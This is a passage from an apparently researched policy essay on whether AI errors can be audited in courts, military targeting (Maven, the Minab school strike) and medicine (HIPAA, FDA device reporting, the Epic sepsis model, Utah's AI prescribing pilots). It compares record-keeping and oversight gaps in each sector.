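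Some mistakes have reached published rulings. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that in 2025 federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew decisions after litigants pointed out nonexistent allegations, misstated case outcomes and made-up quotes. A Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge had signed an order, prepared by the husband's lawyer, that relied on fake cases. When the wife appealed, that lawyer filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were bogus.

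The litigants in the two federal cases could see that the rulings were wrong, but the court record didn't show why. The judges explained about three months later, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals blamed a law student's use of AI and banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate said a law clerk had used an AI tool. He had also removed the faulty order from the public docket, so for a time the official record did not contain the mistake.

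A judge's error has different consequences from a lawyer's. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge who helped write guidelines on AI for other judges, told the ABA Journal that when judges make such mistakes, "it becomes the law." Lawyers in another suit had cited the New Jersey ruling before Neals withdrew it.

Judiciaries have begun to write AI policies, but few of these policies would let an outsider examine what an AI did. Under interim guidance from July 2025, US federal judges and their staff should not delegate core functions such as deciding cases to AI, and should check its output. California required courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy by December 2025, but that rule excludes judges' use of AI in deciding cases, for which the state has only an advisory standard. Guidance for judges in England and Wales allows AI as a secondary tool and includes a reminder that they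 generally do not have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment.

If many judges use the same AI model and it tends to understate a certain kind of argument, the same error could recur across hundreds of rulings, and each judge would see only a few of them. Judges can fairly argue that they should be left alone because they have always used drafts by clerks and proposed orders by lawyers, and they answer for whatever they sign. But a clerk works for one judge on a limited number of cases. Someone would have to compare the logs from many judges to find a model's repeated error, so the EU's future logging duty for AI in the administration of justice could matter more than any single judge's promise to be careful.

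### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a private organization that resolves disputes outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes that the parties have agreed to have decided on documents alone. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past awards. The AI analyzes the claims and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and signs it.

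This design is in some ways more cautious than a judge's private use of a chatbot. Both sides know about the AI and have consented to it. The system also summarizes each side's case, and the parties can correct the summary before the decision. If the AI has missed an invoice, the contractor who sent it has a good chance of noticing. Litigants in the California trial, who don't know whether an AI has reviewed their case, have no such opportunity.

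Correction after the decision is much weaker. Awards are usually private, and US courts can set one aside only on narrow grounds such as corruption, bias or an arbitrator who exceeded their powers. An ordinary mistake of fact or law isn't enough. So even after many completed cases, we would know little about how often the AI errs. Training on past awards also teaches the system to decide as earlier arbitrators did, and nobody knows how often they were right. The human arbitrator is the main safeguard, but may defer to a well-written draft.

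### Errors that nobody can look up

Defenders of AI in the courts can answer that the courts' checks worked. Lawyers have cited invented cases since at least 2023, when an airline's lawyers in New York couldn't find six precedents that their opponent had cited. The opposing lawyers had used ChatGPT, and the judge fined them $5,000. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or suggested that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Few sectors could produce such a list, which exists because filings are public, opponents are paid to check them, and judges write down what they find.

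An invented citation is also unusually easy to catch, because a one-minute search of a legal database shows whether the case exists. A misstated precedent takes longer to catch, since someone has to read the case. A reader can catch a summary that leaves out a party's best argument only by comparing it with the briefs, and the judge may be the only person who sees the summary. A ruling that cites real cases accurately but gives too little weight to one witness may contain nothing that anyone could prove wrong. US appeals courts accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly erroneous, so many errors in weighing witnesses would survive an appeal.

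The count of invented citations therefore doesn't show what share of AI errors in general is detected. If citation-checking software became standard, the count could even mislead courts. Embarrassing cases would become less common, and courts might conclude that AI had become safe for drafting even though omissions and misjudgments continued at the same rate.

Controlled experiments can find errors that no single ruling would reveal. In 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and which side the precedent favored. The model followed the precedent regardless of sympathy, while the judges had tended to be swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. GPT-4o is now an old model and the appeal was artificial, so the result is weak evidence about current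 systems. But a court could run the same kind of test on any drafting tool before using it, and repeat it with each new version. The rules of evidence don't require such testing because a drafting tool isn't evidence.

Small claims would need such tests most, because the parties often have no lawyer and the sums rarely justify a long fight. In California, a plaintiff who loses a small claim can't appeal, while a defendant who appeals gets a new hearing before a different judge. Suppose an AI's summary left out a tenant's receipt, and the first judge ordered the tenant to pay the rent again. On appeal, the second judge might see the receipt and reach the right result. But nobody would have reason to check the summary, so the AI could make the same mistake in later cases.

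## Whether anyone can use the military's logs

The records-first argument counts the military among the places to start, so it matters whether anyone outside the chain of command can use the military's records. Armed forces document their strikes in detail, but a family whose relative is killed in an airstrike may never learn who chose the target or why, whereas a tenant who loses in small claims court can at least read the ruling.

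### What the file on a strike holds

A planned US strike normally begins with an entry in a target database, which gives a site's location and function. Officers add imagery, estimate how many civilians a given weapon would endanger, take legal advice and ask a commander for approval. Video from aircraft and messages between crews then document the attack. Afterwards, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report by Cohen, describes two early stages that cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit its intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

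Reports of civilian deaths can lead to a further review. The monitoring group Airwars has studied more than 1,000 US assessments of civilian harm from the war against Islamic State. Most are short, to suit a fast campaign, but more than a dozen are full inquiries of dozens of pages. The journalist Azmat Khan examined 1,311 such assessments for the New York Times in 2021. Investigators had visited the site in only one and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. The files therefore contain far more about what the cameras recorded than about who was in the building.

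Other countries' records have gaps too. Britain has acknowledged one civilian death from eight years of bombing Islamic State, but Airwars and the Guardian found that the strike that caused it was missing from Britain's list of attacks that killed militants, even though it had targeted three fighters.

### Who may open it

A person needs a security clearance and a "need to know" to read a classified file, and the office that holds the file usually decides whether the person has that need. A command that holds the records of its own mistakes can therefore influence who examines them.

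The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, can read classified files. But the defense secretary may stop an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but they need a subpoena to force the Pentagon to hand over a document. The majority party usually controls subpoenas.

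US courts rarely review military strikes. In 1998, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that officials had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied any link and sued. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 because it considered the decision to attack a political question that judges couldn't review.

Journalists and relatives can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold whatever they have properly classified. A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide errors or avoid embarrassment, but a requester who can't see the file will struggle to show that officials broke this rule.

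In May 2023, a US strike in Syria killed a civilian, Lufti Hasan Masto, whom US forces had mistaken for an al-Qaeda leader. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, admitted the mistake a year later. It said that many of the findings involved classified information that it couldn't share (Cunningham, 2024, *U.S. Central Command finds 2023 U.S. airstrike in Syria killed civilian*). The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the inquiry used ten senior service members and civilians who had not been directly involved in the strike. Outsiders learned that the identification was wrong but not how the error happened, which anyone trying to prevent another would need to know.

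Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy could learn from a strike file which sensors to avoid. But the military can remove such details when it wants to. In October 2015, a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. Less than seven months later, CENTCOM published a redacted investigation report of more than 3,000 pages.

### A directive about weapons

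The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them, but the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

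The 2023 version was still in force when the war with Iran began in February 2026. It is a department policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has required the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of changes and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves.

These reviews don't cover software that recommends targets but leaves the order to attack to a person, so a program that proposes many targets may face less formal scrutiny than a drone that selects one.

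### How Maven works

The Maven Smart System is the best-known program of this kind. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage, and the software company Palantir built the current system around it. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version CENTCOM used in 2024 combined 179 data sources on a single map. Maven's sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents.

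Image-recognition models find possible targets and mark them with a yellow box. A user can check the label, select a target and compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by flight time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this had previously taken eight or nine separate systems.

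Anthropic's language model Claude was added to Maven in late 2024. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could then ask the system for lists of, for example, missile batteries ranked by importance. After an attack, the system could read the damage reports and propose a new list within minutes.

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

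The pace alone doesn't prove that nobody checked the targets. Planners had chosen many of them before the war, and reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, which 21 people could finish in an eight-hour shift. But Maven's appeal is partly that it needs fewer people. CSIS reports that in exercises, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Cutting staff this way is only safe if the people who remain have time to check the software's output.

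Some of Maven's output needs a lot of checking. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, but that its accuracy could fall below 30% in deserts where weather abruptly changes the landscape.

Maven could in principle record every detection, correction and click, because so much of the work takes place in one program. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes such systems as several flawed algorithms that feed into one another. To find which one made a mistake, an investigator would need the output of each, not just the final recommendations. Rerunning the system would also require the same models, but President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on its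 use.

### Iraq, February 2024

On February 2, 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to identify targets for these strikes.

One strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, western Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few meters away. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) traces what the family learned over the next two years. In January 2025 the US Air Force's chief of staff signed a letter of condolence that did not mention the circumstances of the strike. The family says it received no compensation.

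The public record of his death was vague. In December 2024 the US-led task force in Iraq and Syria said that strikes that night had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, but it gave two locations, al-Qaim and a Syrian town, without saying who had died where. In July 2025 a Pentagon report confirmed one man's death. Airwars notes that one source listed al-Rawi among a militia's dead, though most sources described him as a civilian.

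Airwars and The Independent asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication" that AI was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson later said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because finding no sign of AI in one strike means very little if nobody can tell which strikes used it.

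In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, infers that the military isn't keeping records of its targeting assessments. She may be right, but the records could also exist in an office that the spokesperson didn't ask or couldn't access. The civilian-harm reviews wouldn't have shown whether the records exist, because Airwars found that the reviews hadn't examined the technology used to choose targets.

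CENTCOM also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of likely civilian harm. The software may have correctly identified a militia's car when nobody saw al-Rawi beside it, or it may have had no part in the strike. These explanations require different remedies, and CENTCOM could not say which was true.

### Minab, February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, at least two US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same figures. Iranian officials had reported tolls of 168 and at least 175 before the local prosecutor put the number at 156 in April.

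The building had once been part of a neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) showed that someone had fenced it off from the base between 2013 and 2016, opened public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. But the DIA's data still labeled it a military target, and CENTCOM officers used that data to create the strike coordinates.

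At least one analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times investigation. The note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. This resembles the metformin case, in which a hospital had the blood test but the renewal system never received it.

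The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

Databases had also flagged intelligence on potential Iranian targets more generally as badly out of date, according to Cohen's sources, who said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" at the start of the war. US doctrine includes an optional further check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting. It is unclear whether anyone ordered it for this site.

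Staffing was a third weakness. A US official told a PBS NewsHour program carried by WHYY that cuts had shrunk the Pentagon's office for preventing civilian casualties by 90% and the equivalent staff at the Middle East command by two thirds. Bloomberg later reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school's site before the strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

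None of these three failures required AI. An officer with a paper list would also have seen a naval facility listed at that address. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error was more plausible.

In October, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, citing people involved in the internal review. They said Maven had taken in the outdated label and recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Both accounts could be true, since the mistake could have started in the database and Maven could have passed it to commanders before anyone checked it.

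An investigator would therefore want to know whether the warning about old intelligence appeared on the screen where an officer approved the school as a target, and how long the officer looked. The software needs changing if Maven dropped the warning, but if the warning was there, the problem was the officer's training, workload or orders.

### The unreleased inquiry

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the school's site. Within a week, analysts completed the first two stages of the damage assessment, which pointed to US responsibility. A general from outside CENTCOM then led a separate investigation and submitted a report in April.

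CENTCOM still had the report months later. In May its commander told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, an omission Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also said CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, so only a handful of officers could read them while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

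A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. The official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay occurred because the strike needed further examination, since the failures behind it went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. This is plausible, given how old the database error was, but it doesn't explain why officers still planning strikes couldn't see the interviews.

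Analysts may also have had reason to be cautious. A year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The assessment angered the White House, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later fired the agency's director. By contrast, aviation's confidential reporting system works because pilots can report mistakes without losing their licenses.

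In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon to demand the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). They couldn't issue a subpoena because their party was in the minority. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date, and two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had still not released the findings by November 26, more than three weeks after the vote.

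Lawmakers have also asked about AI more broadly. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter from Democrats who feared that the Pentagon had prioritized adopting AI over governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations.

### Whether civilian deaths rose because of Maven

A pattern across many strikes would be better evidence about the technology than the Minab strike alone. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, argues that no evidence supports advocates' claims that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

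Shabibi begins with the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farmworkers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish who was inside.

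A rise in deaths after Maven's introduction doesn't show that Maven caused it. Suppose a military carries out 1,000 strikes a year that kill 50 civilians, then adopts AI and carries out 3,000 that kill 120. Deaths have more than doubled, but deaths per hundred strikes have fallen from five to four. A defender of the AI could cite the lower rate, but a critic could fairly reply that the AI may have made the extra 2,000 strikes possible. Deaths may also have risen because fighting moved into cities or commanders loosened the rules on when to fire.

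The fairest test would compare similar strikes with and without AI, which requires a record of which strikes used it. CENTCOM said it couldn't provide such a record for the Iraq strike. Without one, neither critics nor the Pentagon can prove whether Maven increases or reduces civilian deaths.

### What can be said for the military

Supporters of systems like Maven say a person makes the decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed this was true at Minab, EconoTimes reports. If he is right, no machine acted alone, but the person may still have lacked the information or time to refuse. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval was enough, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

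Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that armies made the same mistakes before AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA, using outdated maps, thought the building was a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the target. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, adds a 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after operators interpreted ambiguous behavior as hostile. She also cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan. A well-designed AI could save lives by preventing such errors.

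The military has also tightened its procedures after past mistakes. A year after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it later hired about 166 people to carry it out. This correction lasted only until the leadership changed. Under Hegseth, Crootof writes, the Pentagon scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions.

It is harder to establish what has changed since Minab. The senators asked in their letter what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a recurrence, and the answer may be in the unreleased report. Some targeting experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents that moves toward this kind of check. Such a check might well have caught the school,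 as long as commanders didn't bypass its warnings too.

Labeling is a more concrete improvement. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the military's satellite analysis, said the agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. That was more than a year after the strike that killed al-Rawi. For later strikes, the label could show an investigator that AI helped produce the intelligence, but only if officers keep it when they copy the information into a target file.

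### Where each case broke down

The audit regime failed in the Iraq case. Either nobody recorded whether AI had helped choose the target, or nobody could find the record two years later, and outsiders can't tell which. Nobody could then correct any fault in the AI, because CENTCOM couldn't say whether AI had been used.

At Minab, capture and retention worked at least in part, since an analyst recorded the change in 2019 and the note survived. But the people choosing targets had no access to it. Correction also failed before the strike, when commanders bypassed the warnings about old intelligence. Afterwards, the military gathered evidence quickly but kept it from Congress, the public and many of its own officers. It is still unknown whether Maven's own logs are complete.

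The military therefore keeps many records but is a poor place to start using AI if the aim is to learn from its errors. Outsiders established much of what happened at Minab from satellite images, videos and lists of the dead, but those sources can't show what Maven recommended or what an officer saw on a screen. Forethought's proposal to treat AI logs as federal records would make evidence of this harder to destroy, but someone independent of the command would still need the power to examine it.

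## Whether privacy law prevents oversight in medicine

The records-first argument would have medicine adopt AI late, partly on the assumption that privacy law keeps auditors from seeing patients' records. Whether that is true depends largely on a list, set by Congress and federal regulators, of who may see a record without the patient's permission. The Pentagon, by contrast, largely decides for itself who may read the file on a strike.

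### What HIPAA forbids and allows

The main US law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It binds health insurers, most doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, and the contractors that handle patients' data for them. They may not disclose information that identifies a patient unless the patient authorizes it or the rules allow it. The rules allow disclosure for treatment, so a hospital can send blood test results to a doctor who is deciding whether to renew a prescription.

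The exceptions for oversight are broad. eCFR's *§ 164.512 Uses and disclosures*, the official text of the regulation, lets a hospital give identifiable records to an agency that oversees health care, for audits, inspections, licensing cases and investigations. The hospital may also give them to a court that orders their release, or to a medical device maker that needs to report injuries or monitor its product's safety. Researchers can get identifiable records without patients' consent if a review board agrees that the privacy risk is minimal and that the study would be impracticable otherwise.

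An oversight agency may receive only the information its job requires, but this limit is weaker than it sounds. A hospital can rely on the agency's own description of what it needs, according to the federal fact sheet *Permitted Uses and Disclosures*.

A more serious weakness is that HIPAA mostly permits disclosure rather than requiring it. The only parties it entitles to see a hospital's records are the patient and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law. Any other auditor needs separate legal authority or the hospital's cooperation.

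HIPAA also makes no provision for outside investigators who lack official approval, such as reporters. ProPublica could test the COMPAS scores because a public records law gave reporters access to them. Reporters have no similar right to the patient records they would need to compare an AI's diagnoses with what later happened to each patient. Privacy law therefore hinders some of the scrutiny that has worked well in criminal justice, though official auditors and approved researchers can still get access to records.

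HIPAA even requires organizations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information (HHS, 2017). In practice, an access log shows which account opened which record and when. If the AI in the metformin case had been connected to the hospital's records, this log could have shown whether the AI ever opened the kidney test, but not how it interpreted the result.

The European Union's ban is wider. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, and it covers almost any organization that handles personal data, including chatbot companies as well as hospitals. The exceptions include research and the safety of health care and medical devices. The GDPR also forbids keeping identifiable data longer than necessary, which gives companies a reason to delete logs. The AI Act, by contrast, will require organizations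 to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but it lets data protection law override that minimum.

### Device rules and their gaps

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. By mid-2025 it had listed more than 1,200 devices that use AI. Most reached the market because the manufacturer showed they were substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, which usually doesn't require a clinical trial.

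Software changes after approval, so in 2022 Congress let manufacturers submit a change plan along with the product. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test each one, and what could go wrong. For example, if the FDA has approved a plan to retrain a scan-reading model for a new brand of scanner, the company can release the retrained model without a new application once it passes the agreed tests. This is faster than in aviation, where the FAA assesses every new version, but it means the FDA relies on the company to run the tests honestly.

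Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that a device in use may have caused, and hospitals have ten working days. Doctors in private practice may report but don't have to. As with aviation's confidential reports, someone first has to notice that the device contributed to the harm. A radiologist who misses a tumor because the software didn't mark it may never think of the software as a cause.

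In a 2025 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues found 943 of these reports between 2010 and 2023 for 823 AI devices. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, so most of the devices had none. Those devices may have been harmless, but the reporting form is also a poor fit for AI. The form covers malfunctions, and a model that works as designed can still do badly on patients who differ from those in its training data.

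The recall record is less reassuring. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices had been involved in 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. More than 40% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The recalls show that manufacturers do find and correct faults, but also that testing before sale missed them. John Lin and colleagues, in the same journal that year, found that the public summaries for more than 95% of 691 AI devices gave no demographic information about the patients in the tests, so outsiders can't use those summaries to check whether a device works equally well across demographic groups.

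Privacy law causes none of these gaps. HIPAA expressly allows the disclosures needed to report injuries. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, so it evidently considered the existing methods inadequate. In January 2026, it loosened its guidance on software that advises doctors, which lets more products into hospitals without FDA review.

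### The Swedish mammography trial

Medicine's best evidence on AI comes from Sweden, which has strict privacy law. Researchers there randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening, as reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In the ordinary kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, according to Lund University, an AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

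Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, ecancer reports.

Some cancers found at screening might never have caused trouble, so finding more of them doesn't prove a benefit. The researchers therefore mainly measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The trial can't establish ecancer's headline claim that AI reduced these diagnoses by 12%, because its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. It did show that AI was no more than 20% worse, which is what the researchers had set out to show.

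To count interval cancers, the researchers had to link each woman's scan to any diagnosis over the following two years. The GDPR did not prevent this, although it is the kind of linking people expect privacy law to prevent.

The trial was slow. The last women joined in December 2022, and by the time the main result appeared in January 2026, the AI being tested was several years old. The trial also tested an AI that works alongside radiologists, so it provides little evidence about software that reads scans alone.

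### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's sepsis warning tool before anyone outside the company published a large test of it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays. The tool raised an alert in 18% of the stays but still missed most of the sepsis cases.

Epic had reported that its model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The Michigan team measured 63%. Epic disputed the study, arguing that hospitals are supposed to tune the model to their own patients, but in 2022 it overhauled the tool and stopped using antibiotic orders as an input.

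The Michigan researchers were independent of Epic but worked at the hospital, so they had lawful access to both the scores and the patients' records. HIPAA did not stop other hospitals from making the same comparison years earlier, but most had no duty to do so, and the FDA had not reviewed the tool. Hospitals did not check the tool against records they already held, and its problems went uncorrected.

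### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's contract with Doctronic is more demanding than anything Epic faced. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) was signed in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It waives no privacy law, yet it requires the company to log every decision point and send the state monthly figures, along with a random sample of cases with patients' identities removed. Pharmacists are told when a prescription renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor.

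Under the contract, a physician reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription is sent, and every decision for the next 1,000 after it is sent. The company then checks 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says the first two limits apply to each group of medicines, which would keep doctors involved for much longer. But Fierce Healthcare reports that a 10% sample comes directly after the first stage, so the plan may have changed.

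Journalists from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the company's figures for January to September. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 cases, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. That rate is about 0.6% if measured against all requests and over 2% if measured against completed ones, and the right comparison is unclear from the summary. The state's own review relies on ten volunteer clinicians.

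These figures can include only the errors that a reviewer could see. The AI checks Surescripts, a network that shows which drugs a patient has picked up, but a pharmacy history doesn't include kidney tests. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy decided not to require access to the patient's full health record. Instead, it said Doctronic should recommend that patients connect their record or accept a free video visit, and should note the reason if they decline both.

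The office had reasons other than privacy law. It worried that a strict rule would exclude patients whose clinics use incompatible systems and people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. It also argued that pharmacists and busy clinics already renew prescriptions with limited information. That comparison is fair, though the office conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease.

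The memorandum is less convincing about which drugs are safe to renew this way. It relies on the approved list excluding "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring", but metformin is on the list, and the memorandum lists kidney function as a relevant test for it. Months after the pilot began, the office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and requiring current laboratory results for some blood thinners.

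Another clause in the contract makes oversight harder by freeing the AI service from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient. The company still has to keep logs for the state, but a patient who suspects a mistake may have fewer records to check than she would after a video call with a doctor. Doctronic must report harm only when it "becomes aware" of it, so if nobody tells the company about the woman in the metformin case, it does not have to report what happened to her.

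Lawsuits could fill part of this gap, since HIPAA lets courts order the disclosure of records, but Doctronic's terms of service discourage lawsuits. In May, Utah's AI office objected to a clause that capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. According to Nonalgorithmic, an August commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* reported that the terms still capped damages and required individual arbitration, which is normally private.

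The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) calls each agreement of this kind "a controlled test". The state does limit the pilot, but the contract's benchmarks have no comparison group like the one in Sweden. They measure approval rates, agreement with doctors, speed and satisfaction. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) was concerned that patients could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years", and none of these benchmarks would detect that unless a reviewing doctor happened to notice.

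The FDA might have filled the gap. State and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). Utah has since approved three more pilots (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). One lets an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels, so a shorter period of full review is easier to defend than it would be for heart drugs.

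### Chatbots outside the rules

Doctronic also runs a free chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, which the company describes as private and anonymous by default. The chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats by the time Doctronic applied to Utah. The contract doesn't cover the chatbot, so a patient who asks it whether to stop taking metformin lacks the state safeguards that would apply if they asked the renewal system about the drug.

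HIPAA binds insurers, providers and their contractors, so it generally does not apply when someone types symptoms into a consumer chatbot. A company can also stay outside the FDA's medical device rules by describing its chatbot as a wellness or general information product. People confide in these chatbots as they would in a therapist, but no licensing board can inspect the conversations, and no rule requires the company to report a suicide to the FDA.

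Federal and state law gives chatbot users some protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead users about their data, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots. Illinois banned AI therapy that year. Utah restricted the sale of what users tell mental health chatbots. From July 2027, California will require companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

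These laws do more for confidentiality than for finding errors. California's reports, for example, will count the referrals a chatbot made but not the conversations in which it should have referred someone and didn't. So oversight in health care is weakest where medical privacy law mostly doesn't apply. That is hard to reconcile with the view that privacy law is what makes medicine difficult to oversee.

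### What a private audit would cost

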